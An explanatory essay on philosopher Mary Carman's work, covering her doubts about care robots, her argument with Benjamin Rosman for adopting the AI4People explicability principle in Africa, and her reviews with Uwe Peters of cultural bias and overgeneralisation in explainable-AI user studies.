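# Mary Carman's ethics of AI and philosophy of emotion

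## Mary Carman's work and her questions about AI

Mary Carman is a philosopher at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg. Most of her writing is about human emotion, particularly how people can act rationally out of anger, care or frustration. A smaller part, mostly written with colleagues, is about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers are building robots to keep lonely people company and to help look after the old and the sick. One of Carman's questions about AI, which she raised in a university magazine in 2025, is why anyone is trying to solve this problem with a robot at all.

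### The question about care robots

Such machines already exist. One is Paro, a small robot seal covered in soft fur. According to the University of Galway, Paro counteracts loneliness by responding to its users, entertaining them and letting them take care of it.

Carman's reasoning appears only in a few lines of an interview by the freelance writer Tamsin Mackay (Mackay, in *Where we MIND humans as much as code*), but the steps are clear enough. She first asks why more people are lonely. If the cause is that families live far apart and work long hours, a robot would not change that, and might make it easier to put up with. She then asks why people are so quick to outsource care. Finally, she worries that we may become less ethical if we hand over work "that makes us deeply human".

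Carman acknowledges the obvious reply that the robots may help, and there is limited evidence for it. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, published in Bioethics Today, describes a pilot study that interviewed older adults and their care partners. Nearly all the interviewees thought a carebot would be a valuable companion against loneliness, and one called it an "emotional support robot". Many also worried that it would talk down to them. The researchers worry too that a robot that displays human traits may deceive people, and that it may cut older people off from human contact. Interviews like these record what people expect of a robot, but they don't show whether people are less lonely after a year with one.

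Even excellent evidence would not resolve Carman's last worry, which is about the people who would otherwise have done the caring. For example, a father's children may lose the habit of visiting him even if he is content with his robot.

Whether they would lose it is an empirical question, and Carman offers no evidence on it in the interview. There are reasons to doubt that they would. Families have long handed care to paid nurses and care homes, and it isn't obvious that a robot is worse for their characters than a nursing home. A daughter who sleeps through the night because a robot is watching her father may be kinder to him in the morning. Some people also have nobody else to care for them. Without the robot they would be alone, and asking what their relatives ought to do doesn't help them much.

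The argument seems strongest where a government or a care company is choosing what to pay for. In the University of Oxford's *How concerned should we be about carebots* (2025), Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green, director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that people who receive care want compassionate human support. They may lose access to it, she says, if policymakers treat technology as the answer to a shortage of carers and an epidemic of loneliness without also investing in human help. She reports that care workers fear worse pay, heavier workloads and unpaid hours spent learning new systems. This version of the worry assumes only that robots are cheaper than human carers, so it doesn't require a theory of how care affects a person's character.

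### Career and publications

Carman received her doctorate in philosophy from King's College London in 2015. She then held postdoctoral posts at Wits and at the Swiss Centre for Affective Sciences in Geneva, according to her profile on The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. She took up her present job at Wits in 2018 and is now a Senior Lecturer.

In her profile in Wits University's *MIND Fellows*, Carman says one of her "driving projects" is a conception of rational agency, the capacity to act for reasons, that "acknowledges our emotional nature". She thinks people often act rationally in acting emotionally, and she wants a theory that explains how. A more familiar view is that emotion interferes with rational agency, so that an angry person acts first and finds reasons later, if at all. Her work on this led her to the social and political side of emotions, and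 from there "indirectly" to the ethics of AI. She doesn't explain how, but a plausible guess is that years of asking whose anger is taken seriously led her to ask whose values get into an ethical guideline.

She has also held some AI-related posts. The author note to *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), by Peters and Carman, lists her as an affiliated expert of the Global AI Ethics Institute and co-chair of a working group on governance and ethics at the International Society for Digital Earth. The society is concerned with computer models of the planet built from geographic data.

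The MIND in the title of her profile stands for Machine Intelligence and Neural Discovery, an institute that Wits opened on 19 November 2024 (Burger, 2024, *Wits MIND to collaborate with industry on fundamental AI research*). The institute studies intelligence in machines, humans and animals, and puts basic science ahead of consumer applications. It began with thirty-four fellows, from fields ranging from computer science and anatomy to philosophy and the creative arts, according to Wits University's *Unlocking intelligence*. Carman was one of them, but she is not in the current fellows' booklet, Wits University's *Fellows 2026* (2026). The founding director, Benjamin Rosman, is a professor of AI and robotics who co-wrote a paper with Carman on whether African researchers should adopt a European principle for AI.

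Carman told Mackay that it is hard to get the "harder sciences to take an ethicist seriously", and that the institute helps because everyone there contributes as an equal. She describes the ethicist's role as asking whether a project should go ahead at all. Even if the project is wonderful, she thinks there is value in someone who questions it and has "the courage to say it". She expects the institute's real disruption to come from how these conversations change researchers' choices.

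She hopes for this influence but gives no example of a project that changed course because a philosopher objected. An ethicist who shares a seminar room with roboticists can raise the question before anyone has built anything, when it is easiest to answer. But the institute also does joint research with IBM and plans to develop valuable technologies with industry, so some of her colleagues will have good reasons to dislike the answer.

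Her publications lean heavily the other way from robots. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, listed twenty-one items by her in June 2026. By a rough count thirteen are about emotion, among them papers on anger, hatred and frustration and reviews of other people's books on anger. Six are about AI, but one of those is a reprint, which leaves five separate pieces of work:

- the paper with Rosman on the European principle;
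- two reviews, with the philosopher Uwe Peters, of studies that test AI explanations on people;
- a paper on fairness and accountability when AI guides disaster relief;
- a paper on AI ethics and geographic data.

One of the remaining two items is about doctors who refuse to provide treatment on grounds of conscience, and the other is about the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu's project to free African philosophy from colonial concepts.

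Although Carman works on both emotion and AI, the list has no paper on machine emotion, for example on whether a chatbot could be angry or should pretend to be. When she writes about anger, she means human anger.

Carman's work on AI and her work on emotion are most closely connected in a talk, Carman and Furman (2025), *ChatGPT me like a friend*, given in Johannesburg in July 2025 with Katherine Furman, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool who works on health policy and distrust. They discussed lay consultation, meaning asking for advice as one would ask a friend. Many people now ask chatbots for such advice. Van Wyk, in *Advisor, confidant and friend (without benefits)*, attributes the appeal to round-the-clock availability, low cost and a feeling of security, and mentions studies in which users mostly preferred chatbots that agreed with them. In the abstract circulated by the University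 of Johannesburg, Carman and Furman suggest two possible problems. People may be wrong to feel at ease with the chatbot and to sense that it shares their values, or the exchange may become emotionally loaded in ways that make it a worse source of knowledge. Both problems concern the person's feelings and could arise even if the chatbot feels nothing.

PhilPeople's *University of Witwatersrand Department of Philosophy* lists one publication by Carman from 2025, a journal introduction written with Lauren Saling, and none from 2026. She does not seem to have stated a view anywhere on the risks of advanced AI.

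### Opaque systems and explainable AI

In most of her published work on AI, Carman assumes that people will build and use the systems, and asks what the people affected by them are owed. Her answer is often an explanation, but explanations are hard to produce because of how machine learning works.

A learning system needs training data. In *Should we trust machines?*, Carman and Rosman describe the data as samples with two parts: features, which are the input measurements, and labels, which are the answers scientists want the system to predict. For a program that diagnoses flu, the features might be a patient's temperature, sore throat and headache, and the label would be whether the patient had flu. The program makes a guess, compares it with the label, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the next guess slightly better. It repeats this for a great many patients, without anyone writing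 down a rule for flu.

With three features and a handful of numbers, a doctor could still see what the program had learned. Large systems have millions or billions of such numbers, and each affects many different outputs. An engineer can print out every one and still not know why a patient got a particular diagnosis. People call such systems opaque, which is different from secret. A bank that hides a simple scoring formula could make its decisions clear to customers by publishing it, but publishing the numbers inside a large learning system explains very little. In The Conversation's *Understanding AI outputs*, Carman and Peters write that often not even the designers fully know how a system reached its decision.

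Explainable AI (XAI) is the attempt to address this, and it takes two forms. A developer can build a system simple enough for people to understand, such as a short checklist of symptoms with points for each. Or the developer can keep the complicated system and add a tool that produces an understandable account of its outputs. Such a tool might change one symptom at a time, record when the diagnosis changes, and report that the fever mattered most. An advantage of the checklist is that the system is itself the explanation. The added tool gives a simplified account of a much more complicated system, and that account can be easy to follow but wrong.

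According to Carman and Peters, engineers need XAI to monitor and correct their models, and users need it to decide whether to trust an output. XAI also has a legal use, since the European Union's AI Act gives citizens a right to an explanation of an AI decision that affects their other rights. Carman and Peters think systems have to be explainable in high-stakes areas such as medicine, but not in every area.

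These uses of "explainable" AI call for different explanations. The engineer looking for a fault wants detail that would be useless to the patient deciding whether to take the pills. Whether an explanation is understandable depends on who it is for, so a developer has to find out who that is. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) ask whether researchers have looked beyond Western users in doing so.

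A good explanation also doesn't fix a system that learned from the wrong data. Carman and Rosman mention using mobile phone records to estimate how many people are in an area before and after a disaster. The poorest and most vulnerable people are less likely to own a phone, so the method could be perfectly transparent and still miss those who most need aid.

### African communitarianism

The other idea that runs through Carman's work is African communitarianism, a family of ethical views, drawn from African thought, that give community and relationships a central moral place. In *Disruptive Emotions and Affective Injustice Within an African-Inspired Relational Ethics*, Carman (2024) takes two widely accepted tenets from the philosopher Anthony Oyowe. The first is that a person necessarily stands within a network of relationships. The second is that communal harmony is good in itself, even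 if it brings no further benefit such as wealth or safety. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye lists the central values as peace, harmony, stability, solidarity, and mutual reciprocity and sympathy.

The best-known expression of the outlook is the southern African ethic of ubuntu, often put as "I am because we are". In Wits University's *Can Ubuntu survive the age of AI?* (2026), Rennie Naidoo, also of Wits, explains it as the idea that our obligations to one another shape us as persons. Naidoo also asks what happens to care and obligation when machines mediate more of our relationships, which is close to Carman's question about robots. Carman doesn't appeal to ubuntu in the interview, but it clearly fits her question. If people become who they are partly by looking after each other, then both the giver and the receiver lose something when that care is handed over. At least one other South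 African philosopher has published on this subject. Nelson Mandela University's *Dr Karabo Maiyane* lists a paper by Maiyane titled "Robots and Dignity: An Afro-communitarian Argument in Eldercare".

Academic philosophers developed these values into theories, which are not a survey of what Africans believe. Carman notes that they did so partly in response to centuries of colonial contempt for African thought. The philosophers disagree with each other, sometimes sharply.

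Archbishop Desmond Tutu wrote that people should avoid anything that undermines harmony "like the plague", and he counted anger and resentment among the things that corrode it. Carman, following the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, reads this as a theory that people should aim for as much harmony as possible. Colin Chasi thinks the pursuit of harmony can involve much more conflict. He argues that even violence can be justified when it serves a more just social order, as in the fights against colonialism and apartheid, and he includes Nelson Mandela among those who used violence well. Chasi also quotes Kwame Nkrumah's complaint that Africans are constantly told how peace-loving they are, with the implication that revolution would be against their nature, so praising harmony can be a way to discourage dissent.

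Metz himself shifts final value to each individual's *capacity* for harmonious relationship, and holds that the right response to that capacity is respect. For him, harmonious relationship means sharing a way of life with others and caring about how well their lives go. In his theory, a person with this capacity has full moral status even if they have never been in a relationship. Carman agrees with Oyowe and the philosopher Lucy Allais, who object that this puts the individual back at the centre, where communitarians had put the community.

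The differences would matter to anyone judging a care robot by "African values". These philosophers do not discuss robots in the works at issue, so the following extrapolates from their views. If harmony is the goal, a robot that soothes a lonely man and spares his family a quarrel might look like a success. Chasi's readers would want to know whether the quiet hid neglect. On Metz's view, the man is someone others could share a life with, and the robot seal on his lap does not do that on their behalf.

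## Should a European principle of explicability guide AI research in Africa?

In a paper published online in 2020 and as a book chapter in 2023, Carman and Benjamin Rosman ask whether researchers in Africa should adopt the principle of explicability, an ethical rule from a European group. The principle requires that an AI system's workings be intelligible and that someone be accountable for them. Carman and Rosman answer yes. They think the principle can help people develop AI that is sensitive to African interests and values, and that it can also help with some of the technical problems of machine learning.

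### The AI4People framework

The group, AI4People, started work in February 2018. The philosopher Luciano Floridi chaired its committee of twelve experts. In *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six existing lists, containing forty-seven principles in total, rather than writing another from scratch. The lists came from a conference at Asilomar, the University of Montreal, the engineers' association IEEE, an advisory group of the European Commission, a committee of the British House of Lords, and the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups.

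Most of these fitted under four principles that medical ethicists already use: do good, do no harm, respect people's right to decide for themselves (autonomy), and be fair. But all six documents also referred to understanding AI decisions and holding someone to account for them, which the medical principles don't cover. Floridi and colleagues therefore added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines the questions "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?"

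Suppose a health ministry uses a program to decide which districts get mosquito nets first, and one district ranks near the bottom. The principle of explicability requires that an official be able to find out why, and that some person or office be accountable for the ranking. The official might find that clinics in the district recorded few malaria cases. If that is because the district has few clinics, the official can notice the mistake, and the people without nets have someone to complain to. Floridi and colleagues think the other four principles depend on this one, since nobody can judge whether the program is fair or harmful without some idea of how it works.

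"AI4People" (Floridi et al., 2018) calls its framework "a European approach" that should complement others, and its twenty recommendations are for Europe. But it offers its five principles as a basis for adopting AI "in society at large". None of the six lists of principles it draws on came from an African institution.

### The worry about outside values

Values vary between cultures, and developers can easily mistake their own society's values for universal ones. Carman and Rosman think this matters especially in Africa because outsiders have so often imposed their values there. In a 2021 article for general readers, they compare the problem to biased training data. A system can entrench an injustice because its data leave some people out, and a framework can do the same if its authors never consider that other people might hold different values. They concede that the lack of African voices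 might not matter if the principles were universal.

Respect for autonomy is their example of a principle that may not be. Critics in bioethics say that it does not adequately account for the communitarian values common across Africa, and that effective medical interventions there may require exceptions to it. In *AI4people − an ethical framework for a good AI society*, Ammah, Lütge and colleagues (2024) describe a similar conflict between the principle and the practices of the Ga people, who live mainly in Accra, Ghana's capital. They write that Ga people often decide jointly or ask their kinsmen for guidance, so a principle about what individuals may decide for themselves fits badly.

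The conflict may be smaller than it looks. A woman who consults her uncles before agreeing to an operation is still making her own choice, provided she is free not to consult them. If she isn't free, she is someone the principle is meant to protect. AI4People's version of autonomy is also mostly about machines. It holds that humans should keep the power to decide which decisions to hand over to machines, and should be able to take them back. A village council could hold that power, as an individual could.

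Still, the medical debate shows that a widely respected principle can cause problems when people apply it in a new place. Explicability might too, and Carman and Rosman devote part of their paper to possible reasons not to apply it in Africa.

### The case for adopting it anyway

Explicability has an advantage over autonomy here because it leaves open what a good decision would be. An official who learns how the program ranked the districts can object on whatever grounds matter locally, for instance that the ranking gives nets to one half of a community and not the other. She doesn't have to share the programmers' ethical outlook. Anyone who worries about foreign assumptions has an extra reason to want explanations, since an opaque program built abroad would hide those assumptions.

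There is some direct but thin evidence that the principle fits an African ethical tradition. Ammah and colleagues, who cite Carman and Rosman's paper, find that explicability agrees well with Ga ethics. Their main evidence is a prayer from the ceremony at which a Ga family presents a new baby to the community. One line asks that the child's kinsmen be able to provide for it, which they interpret as expressing intelligibility and clear accountability. But they also use the line to support the principle of doing no harm, and again to show that Ga values conflict with individual autonomy. A line that can be read in all three ways is weak evidence for any of them. Lütge, one of Ammah's co-authors, also belonged to the group that wrote the AI4People framework. It would be more informative to ask people in Accra what they would want to know about an AI decision that affected them.

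Even if the principle suits African societies, explanations written elsewhere may not. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the example of a program that assesses whether someone is creditworthy. Its explanations may be irrelevant or incomprehensible where people pay mostly in cash. AI4People says individuals should be able to get an explanation, but where families make decisions together, the family may need it.

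Accountability is harder to arrange. Carman and Rosman end their paper by asking who is accountable for how a decision-making system works, leaving legal responsibility aside. In the case of the mosquito nets, a foreign company might have built the program, a local university might have supplied the data, and the ministry might have bought it without asking many questions, so each could blame the others. The district could have a perfect explanation of the ranking and still not know which of them is accountable.

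### Local knowledge and technical progress

Carman and Rosman's other reason for adopting the principle is that it would help machine-learning research itself. They think researchers should want just, fair and intelligible systems partly because working towards them can advance the field.

Their 2021 article gives two examples of systems that could fail because developers misjudged local conditions. One is the population estimate from phone records, which misses people without phones. The other is computer vision software that identifies buildings in images, which will probably do worse where people build with different materials. Both examples come from a paper on AI in disaster risk management that Carman and Rosman wrote with colleagues and published in the journal Patterns in 2021. Carman and Rosman warn that mistakes of this kind could affect anything from the delivery of disaster aid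 to the performance of autonomous systems.

As an example of the second failure, suppose a program learns to recognise houses from pictures of brick walls and tiled roofs. After a flood, relief planners use it to count the houses in a settlement with mud walls and corrugated iron roofs. The program misses many of them, so the planners send too little aid.

An explanation could help the developers here. If an XAI tool highlights the parts of each picture that the program relied on, and these are nearly always roof tiles, the developers know what kind of pictures to collect next. The improved program would also be fairer, and Carman and Rosman need this sort of case for their argument.

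The phone records example fits the argument less well, because nothing about that method is hidden. To see the problem, somebody has to know who in the area owns a phone. The example therefore supports the 2021 article's main recommendation, to include people from different backgrounds in designing datasets and choosing the values that guide the work, more than it supports the claim that explicability improves the technology.

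### Robbins's objections

Scott Robbins, then a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks the whole principle is a mistake. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) criticizes AI4People's principle, among others. He doesn't respond to Carman and Rosman, whose paper appeared later.

He first objects that whether an explanation is owed depends on the decision and has little to do with who or what makes it. His daughter owes him an explanation if she hits her brother, but not if she suddenly starts dancing, and it would be silly to require that children in general be explicable. He thinks it would be just as silly to demand explanations from every AI system, because many of them do nothing risky. One program he mentions listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and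 was thirty seconds faster on average. If the program misses a case, he says, the caller is no worse off than without it, though he acknowledges the concern that operators might stop trusting their own judgement. A rule that kept this program out of use because its decisions can't be explained would be a bad rule.

This is a good objection to a principle that covers all AI without exception, but few people seem to want such a principle. AI4People's recommendation is about systems that make "socially significant decisions". Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, proposes treating explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless something more important outweighs it. Saving lives could outweigh it in the emergency calls case.

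Robbins replies to such qualifications that once someone has specified which decisions need explaining, the principle is no longer about AI. One possible answer comes from *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, a paper about medicine, which argues that human decisions, unlike AI's, can be explained by their social environments. If a doctor prescribes a drug, her training and the hospital's guidelines largely explain why. An opaque program has no such background, so there is some reason to have a special rule for it.

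Robbins's examples look different when the programs are used in an African hospital or call centre. If an ambulance service in Kampala bought the cardiac-arrest program, it could learn very little from the figure of 93 per cent unless the callers in the test spoke the same languages as callers in Kampala. Robbins also describes a program that detects cancerous moles better than dermatologists do but performs poorly on dark skin. He says the poor performance has nothing to do with explicability, because the program doesn't use skin colour as a reason for anything.

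Robbins is right that an explanation might not reveal this, and Carman and Rosman's example of phone records supports him. But someone should still have to test the program on the patients who will depend on it and answer for the results. The accountability part of the principle requires this, and Robbins's arguments don't address it because they are about explanations.

Robbins's cleverest objection is the "catch" in his title. Suppose a bank uses machine learning to decide on loans, and the program explains each decision. The explanation is useful only if someone at the bank can tell acceptable reasons, such as a high income compared with rent, from unacceptable ones, such as the applicant's height. But if the bank already knows which reasons are acceptable, Robbins argues, it can write them into an ordinary program with explicit rules and doesn't need machine learning.

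The weak step in Robbins's argument is the move from recognising a bad reason to being able to write all the rules. A loan officer can see that height shouldn't matter without knowing how to weigh forty legitimate facts about an applicant against each other. Machine learning is useful for finding those weights. Where a bank could write good rules by hand, it should probably do so, but that would satisfy the principle of explicability, since anyone could see how the program works. Robbins and the defenders of the principle would then disagree only about cases where handwritten rules do much worse than machine learning.

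Carman and Rosman could add that Robbins assumes there is one list of acceptable reasons. A program might count the school fees a loan applicant pays for her nephews as a drain on her income. In a community where people are expected to support their relatives, a local lender might see the same payments as a sign that she is reliable. If a bank's head office in another country wrote the program's rules, the people there might not notice that counting the fees against her was a choice. If the program's refusal comes with an explanation, the local lender can challenge it.

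Robbins also thinks the explanation should go to whoever uses the program, such as the lender or the doctor, because that person has to control the decision. Cheon thinks explicability also serves the people affected by the decision, who need good grounds for trusting it. Cheon's view seems closer to what Carman and Rosman need, because they worry about communities that live with systems designed by others and will often not operate those systems themselves.

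Robbins hardly disagrees with Carman and Rosman about technical progress, since he accepts that explanations can teach researchers something. If a diagnostic program relied on a patient's exact eye colour, for example, doctors could investigate whether eye colour is linked to the disease. He concludes that people have this kind of reason to build explicable AI, but no moral duty to do it. So he could accept much of what Carman and Rosman say about research and still reject their ethical argument.

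### Yilma's doubts about African AI ethics

Kinfe Yilma, a legal scholar at the University of Leeds, agrees in *Ethics of AI in Africa* (2025) that Western ideas dominate AI ethics. Many writers want to correct this with ubuntu, the southern African ethic of interdependence, but Yilma doubts that it can.

Yilma thinks ubuntu is too vague. It is hard to say what a developer should do differently after hearing that a person is a person through other people. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights included ubuntu in a list of African values in 2021, but listed "communitarian ethos" separately, although ubuntu is itself communitarian. Yilma also doubts that ubuntu belongs to the whole continent, or even that it is firmly established in the south. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 mentioned it, but the current one doesn't.

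He then looked for ubuntu in the AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's came close, with a list of values that included peace and solidarity, but it didn't use the word. The African Union's strategy of July 2024 mentions ubuntu and calls for ethical guidelines that "respect" such values, but doesn't explain what that would involve.

Some of this evidence is weaker than he suggests. Government strategies are a poor guide to what people value, particularly when officials wrote them mainly with economic development in mind, as he reports. The Western frameworks are often vague too. Floridi and colleagues found that "justice" in their six documents could mean correcting past discrimination, sharing benefits or preventing new harms, but they still kept it as a principle.

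But his complaint about the gap between values and practice is hard to dismiss. Barrett and colleagues (2025), who analysed fifty documents to find African values that could guide data science, also say it can be difficult to see how the proposed principles translate into current practice.

Yilma doesn't cite Carman and Rosman, and their conclusion doesn't depend on ubuntu. Carman and Rosman don't need a complete African theory of AI ethics to ask whether one existing principle is compatible with the societies that would use it. They also acknowledge that Africa has many cultures and that they say "Africa" for convenience. Their best reply to Yilma is probably to check compatibility one place and one system at a time.

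But his criticism does apply to them in one respect. Anyone who says that a principle is sensitive to African values has to know what those values are in the case at hand. And the call to include more Africans in choosing the values leaves open which Africans to include. A minister, a software engineer in Lagos and a farmer waiting for flood relief may want quite different things.

Some governments have already adopted such a principle, including Egypt, whose 2023 Charter for Responsible AI has "transparency and explainability" among its five principles. According to Yilma, the charter is meant as Egypt's interpretation of international guidelines, including the European Union's, but he finds no distinctively Egyptian view in it. Carman and Rosman would presumably welcome the principle, but they would be less happy if nobody had first asked, as they did, whether it suited the country.

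Yilma suspects that the strategies neglect ethics partly because they were drafted mostly by government ministries for digital affairs. South Africa could do better on this count, since Rosman now leads its AI policy panel, according to Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa’s AI policy panel*.

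## Are AI explanations tested on people from different cultures?

XAI researchers usually test whether AI explanations work by running user studies, in which they record how people understand, judge or use the explanations they are shown. Uwe Peters of Utrecht University and Carman reviewed these studies in two papers from 2023 and 2024. They found that researchers had mostly tested Westerners and then written about people in general. They also suspect that many people elsewhere would prefer a different kind of explanation, though they have much less evidence for that.

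Peters is the first author of both papers and did most of the work. According to the author note to the 2023 paper, Peters designed the study, analyzed the data and developed the argument, while both he and Carman collected data and edited. They divided the work on the 2024 paper similarly, except that Peters also wrote the first draft and Carman helped classify the studies. Carman is the first author of the article that presents the 2024 results to general readers.

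### Two ways to explain a decision

In The Conversation, Carman and Peters give two explanations for why a driver stops at a red traffic light. One is that the driver believes the light is red and doesn't want to break the rules. This is an internalist explanation, because it cites the driver's inner states. The other is that the light is red and the rules require drivers to stop. This is an externalist explanation, because it cites something outside the driver, such as a role, a norm or a circumstance.

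An AI system's output can come with either an internalist or an externalist explanation. If a program has diagnosed flu, an internalist explanation might list the patient's symptoms and add that "the classifier thinks you have flu". An externalist explanation would list the same symptoms but add that the program produces this output because it was trained on diagnostic criteria.

Most XAI tools for the general public give internalist explanations, often with words such as "thinks" or "knows". Many researchers defend these explanations as short, easy to understand and what people expect. Peters and Carman (2024) ask which people expect them. Psychologists have found that people in individualist cultures, who tend to see themselves as independent of others, explain behaviour mainly by character, attitudes and beliefs. People in collectivist cultures, who tend to see themselves as interdependent,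 refer more to norms, roles and economic circumstances.

Individualist cultures are mostly in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries, which have about 12 per cent of the world's population. Peters and Carman therefore suggest that the usual AI explanations may satisfy many Americans but leave many people in India or China dissatisfied and less willing to trust the system. They make an exception for engineers who have to repair the system.

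The psychologists asked people to explain what other people did, and this argument assumes that people want the same kinds of explanation from AI. But someone in Delhi who explains a neighbour's behaviour by his family duties may not want anything similar from a computer program. Peters and Carman themselves cite a study in which participants from non-WEIRD countries stressed that virtual agents are artificial, while those from WEIRD countries stressed how human they seem. That is some reason to drop the word "thinks" from AI explanations outside the West, but also a reason to doubt that people's habits of explaining each other carry over to machines.

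### The 2024 review

To find out whether XAI researchers had considered cultural differences, Peters and Carman searched three databases in July 2022 and got 2,523 results. They excluded duplicates, papers not in English, papers that hadn't tested explanations on people, and studies with five or fewer participants, and added fourteen papers found through citations. The final set had 206 studies published between January 2012 and July 2022, nearly all of them since 2019.

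Peters and Carman each coded every paper separately. They recorded where the participants came from and whether the researchers showed awareness that culture might affect the results. They also recorded whether a paper contained an unrestricted conclusion, meaning a finding worded as true of users or people in general. One of their examples is "humans often fail to trust an AI when they should". A restricted version would say only that the participants often failed to trust the AI when they should have. Two other researchers classified the conclusions in a quarter of the data, and their agreement with Peters and Carman was substantial.

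In 93.7 per cent of the papers, the researchers showed no awareness that people from different cultures might react differently to AI explanations. In 48.1 per cent, they didn't report their participants' country or region. In 81.3 per cent of the remaining 107 papers, they sampled only WEIRD populations, and 70.1 per cent of the 107 contained unrestricted conclusions. Fifty-three papers reported participants from the United States, thirteen from Britain, five from China and four from India. One reported participants from Africa, without naming a country.

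Researchers focused on internalist explanations in 88.8 per cent of the 206 papers. Only seven papers considered explanations that cite social rules, contexts or social functions, the kind Peters and Carman think people in collectivist cultures may want.

Peters and Carman then checked whether thirty-four literature reviews of XAI user studies addressed the problem. Twenty-eight didn't mention that cultural differences might limit the results, and thirty-two didn't comment on WEIRD sampling. Only one warned about overgeneralising, and Peters and Carman point out that the same review went on to overgeneralise in a claim about when "people tend to distrust automated aids".

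### Broad claims and diverse samples

Broad claims would be less of a problem if the researchers who made them had tested a wide range of people. Peters and Carman checked this by sorting the 107 papers by the kind of sample and the kind of conclusion:

| Participants | Restricted conclusions | Unrestricted conclusions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 24 | 63 | 87 |
| Mixed | 4 | 7 | 11 |
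| Only non-WEIRD | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 32 | 75 | 107 |

Mixed samples appear in 7 of the 75 papers with unrestricted conclusions (about 9 per cent) and 4 of the 32 papers with restricted conclusions (about 13 per cent). The figure is slightly lower for the unrestricted papers, whereas it should be clearly higher if researchers had made broad claims because they had tested diverse groups. A gap at least this large would turn up by chance about half the time if there were no real connection (p = 0.51).

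With only eleven mixed samples, the test could easily miss a modest connection. The number of countries in each study leans slightly the other way. Researchers sampled a single country or region in 75 per cent of the unrestricted papers and 81 per cent of the restricted ones, although the overall difference in the number of countries was again within chance. These data are therefore too thin to show that the breadth of a claim is unrelated to the diversity of the sample. The main complaint rests instead on the sixty-three of 107 papers in which researchers tested only people from WEIRD countries and then drew a conclusion about people or users in general.

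Peters and Carman accept that a generalisation of this kind can be justified. Researchers might, for example, have good reasons to think that culture doesn't affect how quickly people read a chart. But they should then give those reasons, and hardly any did.

The coding was strict, though, because a single broad sentence made a paper count as unrestricted, even if the researchers had been careful everywhere else. Peters and Carman reason that papers go through several revisions, so a broad claim that survives is probably intended. This inference seems hasty, because researchers also cut words to fit an abstract, and "users prefer" is shorter than "most of our American participants preferred". Carman and Peters would fail their own test, because they write in The Conversation that "XAI developers are not sensitive to potential cultural differences", a claim about developers in general based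 on a set of English-language papers.

The 70.1 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of how researchers write than of what they believe. It still matters because a developer who reads only the abstract will see only the broad claim.

### The 2023 review of sample sizes

The 2023 review covers 220 studies and began from the same search, so the two reviews overlap heavily and don't confirm each other independently. Peters and Carman mainly wanted to know whether researchers had justified the number of people they tested. Quantitative researchers usually do this with a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs for a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Peters and Carman found no justification of any kind in 88.2 per cent of the papers, and unrestricted conclusions in 68.2 per cent.

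In 107 of the 152 studies meant to test only lay people, they also found no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background. Many of these participants came from crowdsourcing websites and could have been programmers, who may find a chart of importance scores much easier to read than a hospital patient would.

The link between sample size and broad claims is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Among the 126 quantitative studies, those with unrestricted conclusions tended to have larger samples, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .061, against the usual threshold of .05). The difference was significant when Peters and Carman excluded papers that hadn't been peer reviewed (p = .027).

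Peters and Carman kept the unreviewed papers in their main analysis to see how researchers generalise before reviewers correct them. That is a reasonable aim, but their statement that there was "no evidence" of a correlation between sample size and the breadth of conclusions depends on including those papers. The correlation was similarly weak with them (.17) and without them (.21). Peters and Carman describe it better in the 2024 paper, where they write that breadth was "only poorly correlated" with sample size.

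Larger samples from the same population wouldn't solve the cultural problem. A researcher who tests a thousand Americans instead of a hundred still learns nothing new about patients in Accra.

### Recommendations

Across the two papers, Peters and Carman recommend that XAI researchers:

- justify their sample sizes, where feasible with a power analysis;
- ask participants about relevant background, such as technical training, and report where they come from;
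- say how far their conclusions apply, with phrases such as "US users" or by using the past tense;
- recruit through Prolific or LabintheWild, websites with more varied participants, in preference to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where about 80 per cent of the workers are American;
- work with researchers or participants from other cultures.

They also want journals to choose reviewers from more cultures and to ask authors for a statement of the limits of their findings.

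Peters and Carman's advice about tense is their weakest recommendation. In one of their model corrections, they change "users understand" to "users understood", and the claim then counts as restricted. The new sentence is more accurate, but every XAI researcher could follow this advice without testing any more people.

Their advice on measuring culture is more useful. They suggest recording each participant's nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, home language and individualist or collectivist attitudes separately, then checking which best predicts reactions to an explanation. Such a study could show that home language matters more than nationality, or that none of these factors matters much.

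### The evidence that preferences differ

None of the 206 studies compared people's reactions to internalist and externalist explanations. Peters and Carman acknowledge that they "currently lack the data" to tell whether people from different cultures would react differently, and they rely on the psychological research instead.

Lavelle (2019), in *The impact of culture on mindreading*, describes two of the studies they cite. In one, from 1984, the psychologist Joan Miller collected explanations of a road accident. A passenger falls off a motorcycle, and the driver, an attorney, takes him to hospital but leaves for court without waiting for a diagnosis. The passenger later dies. One Hindu participant mentioned the driver's duty to his client, and said the passenger might not have looked badly hurt and the driver might have been nervous or confused. An American participant called the driver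 irresponsible and aggressive in pursuing his career, and thought he was in shock.

In the other study, from 1994, Morris and Peng compared newspaper reports of two mass murders, one by a Chinese graduate student and the other by an Irish-American postal worker. American newspapers wrote about the killers' bad temper and mental instability. Chinese-language newspapers wrote about how the student got on with his advisor and the pressure on top students in China.

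These are differences of emphasis. The Hindu participant also considered the driver's state of mind, but gave more weight to the situation than the American did. If people react to AI in the same way, many might like explanations with more context. That wouldn't mean they find internalist explanations unacceptable, so Peters and Carman's suggestion that some may "require" externalist ones goes beyond these examples.

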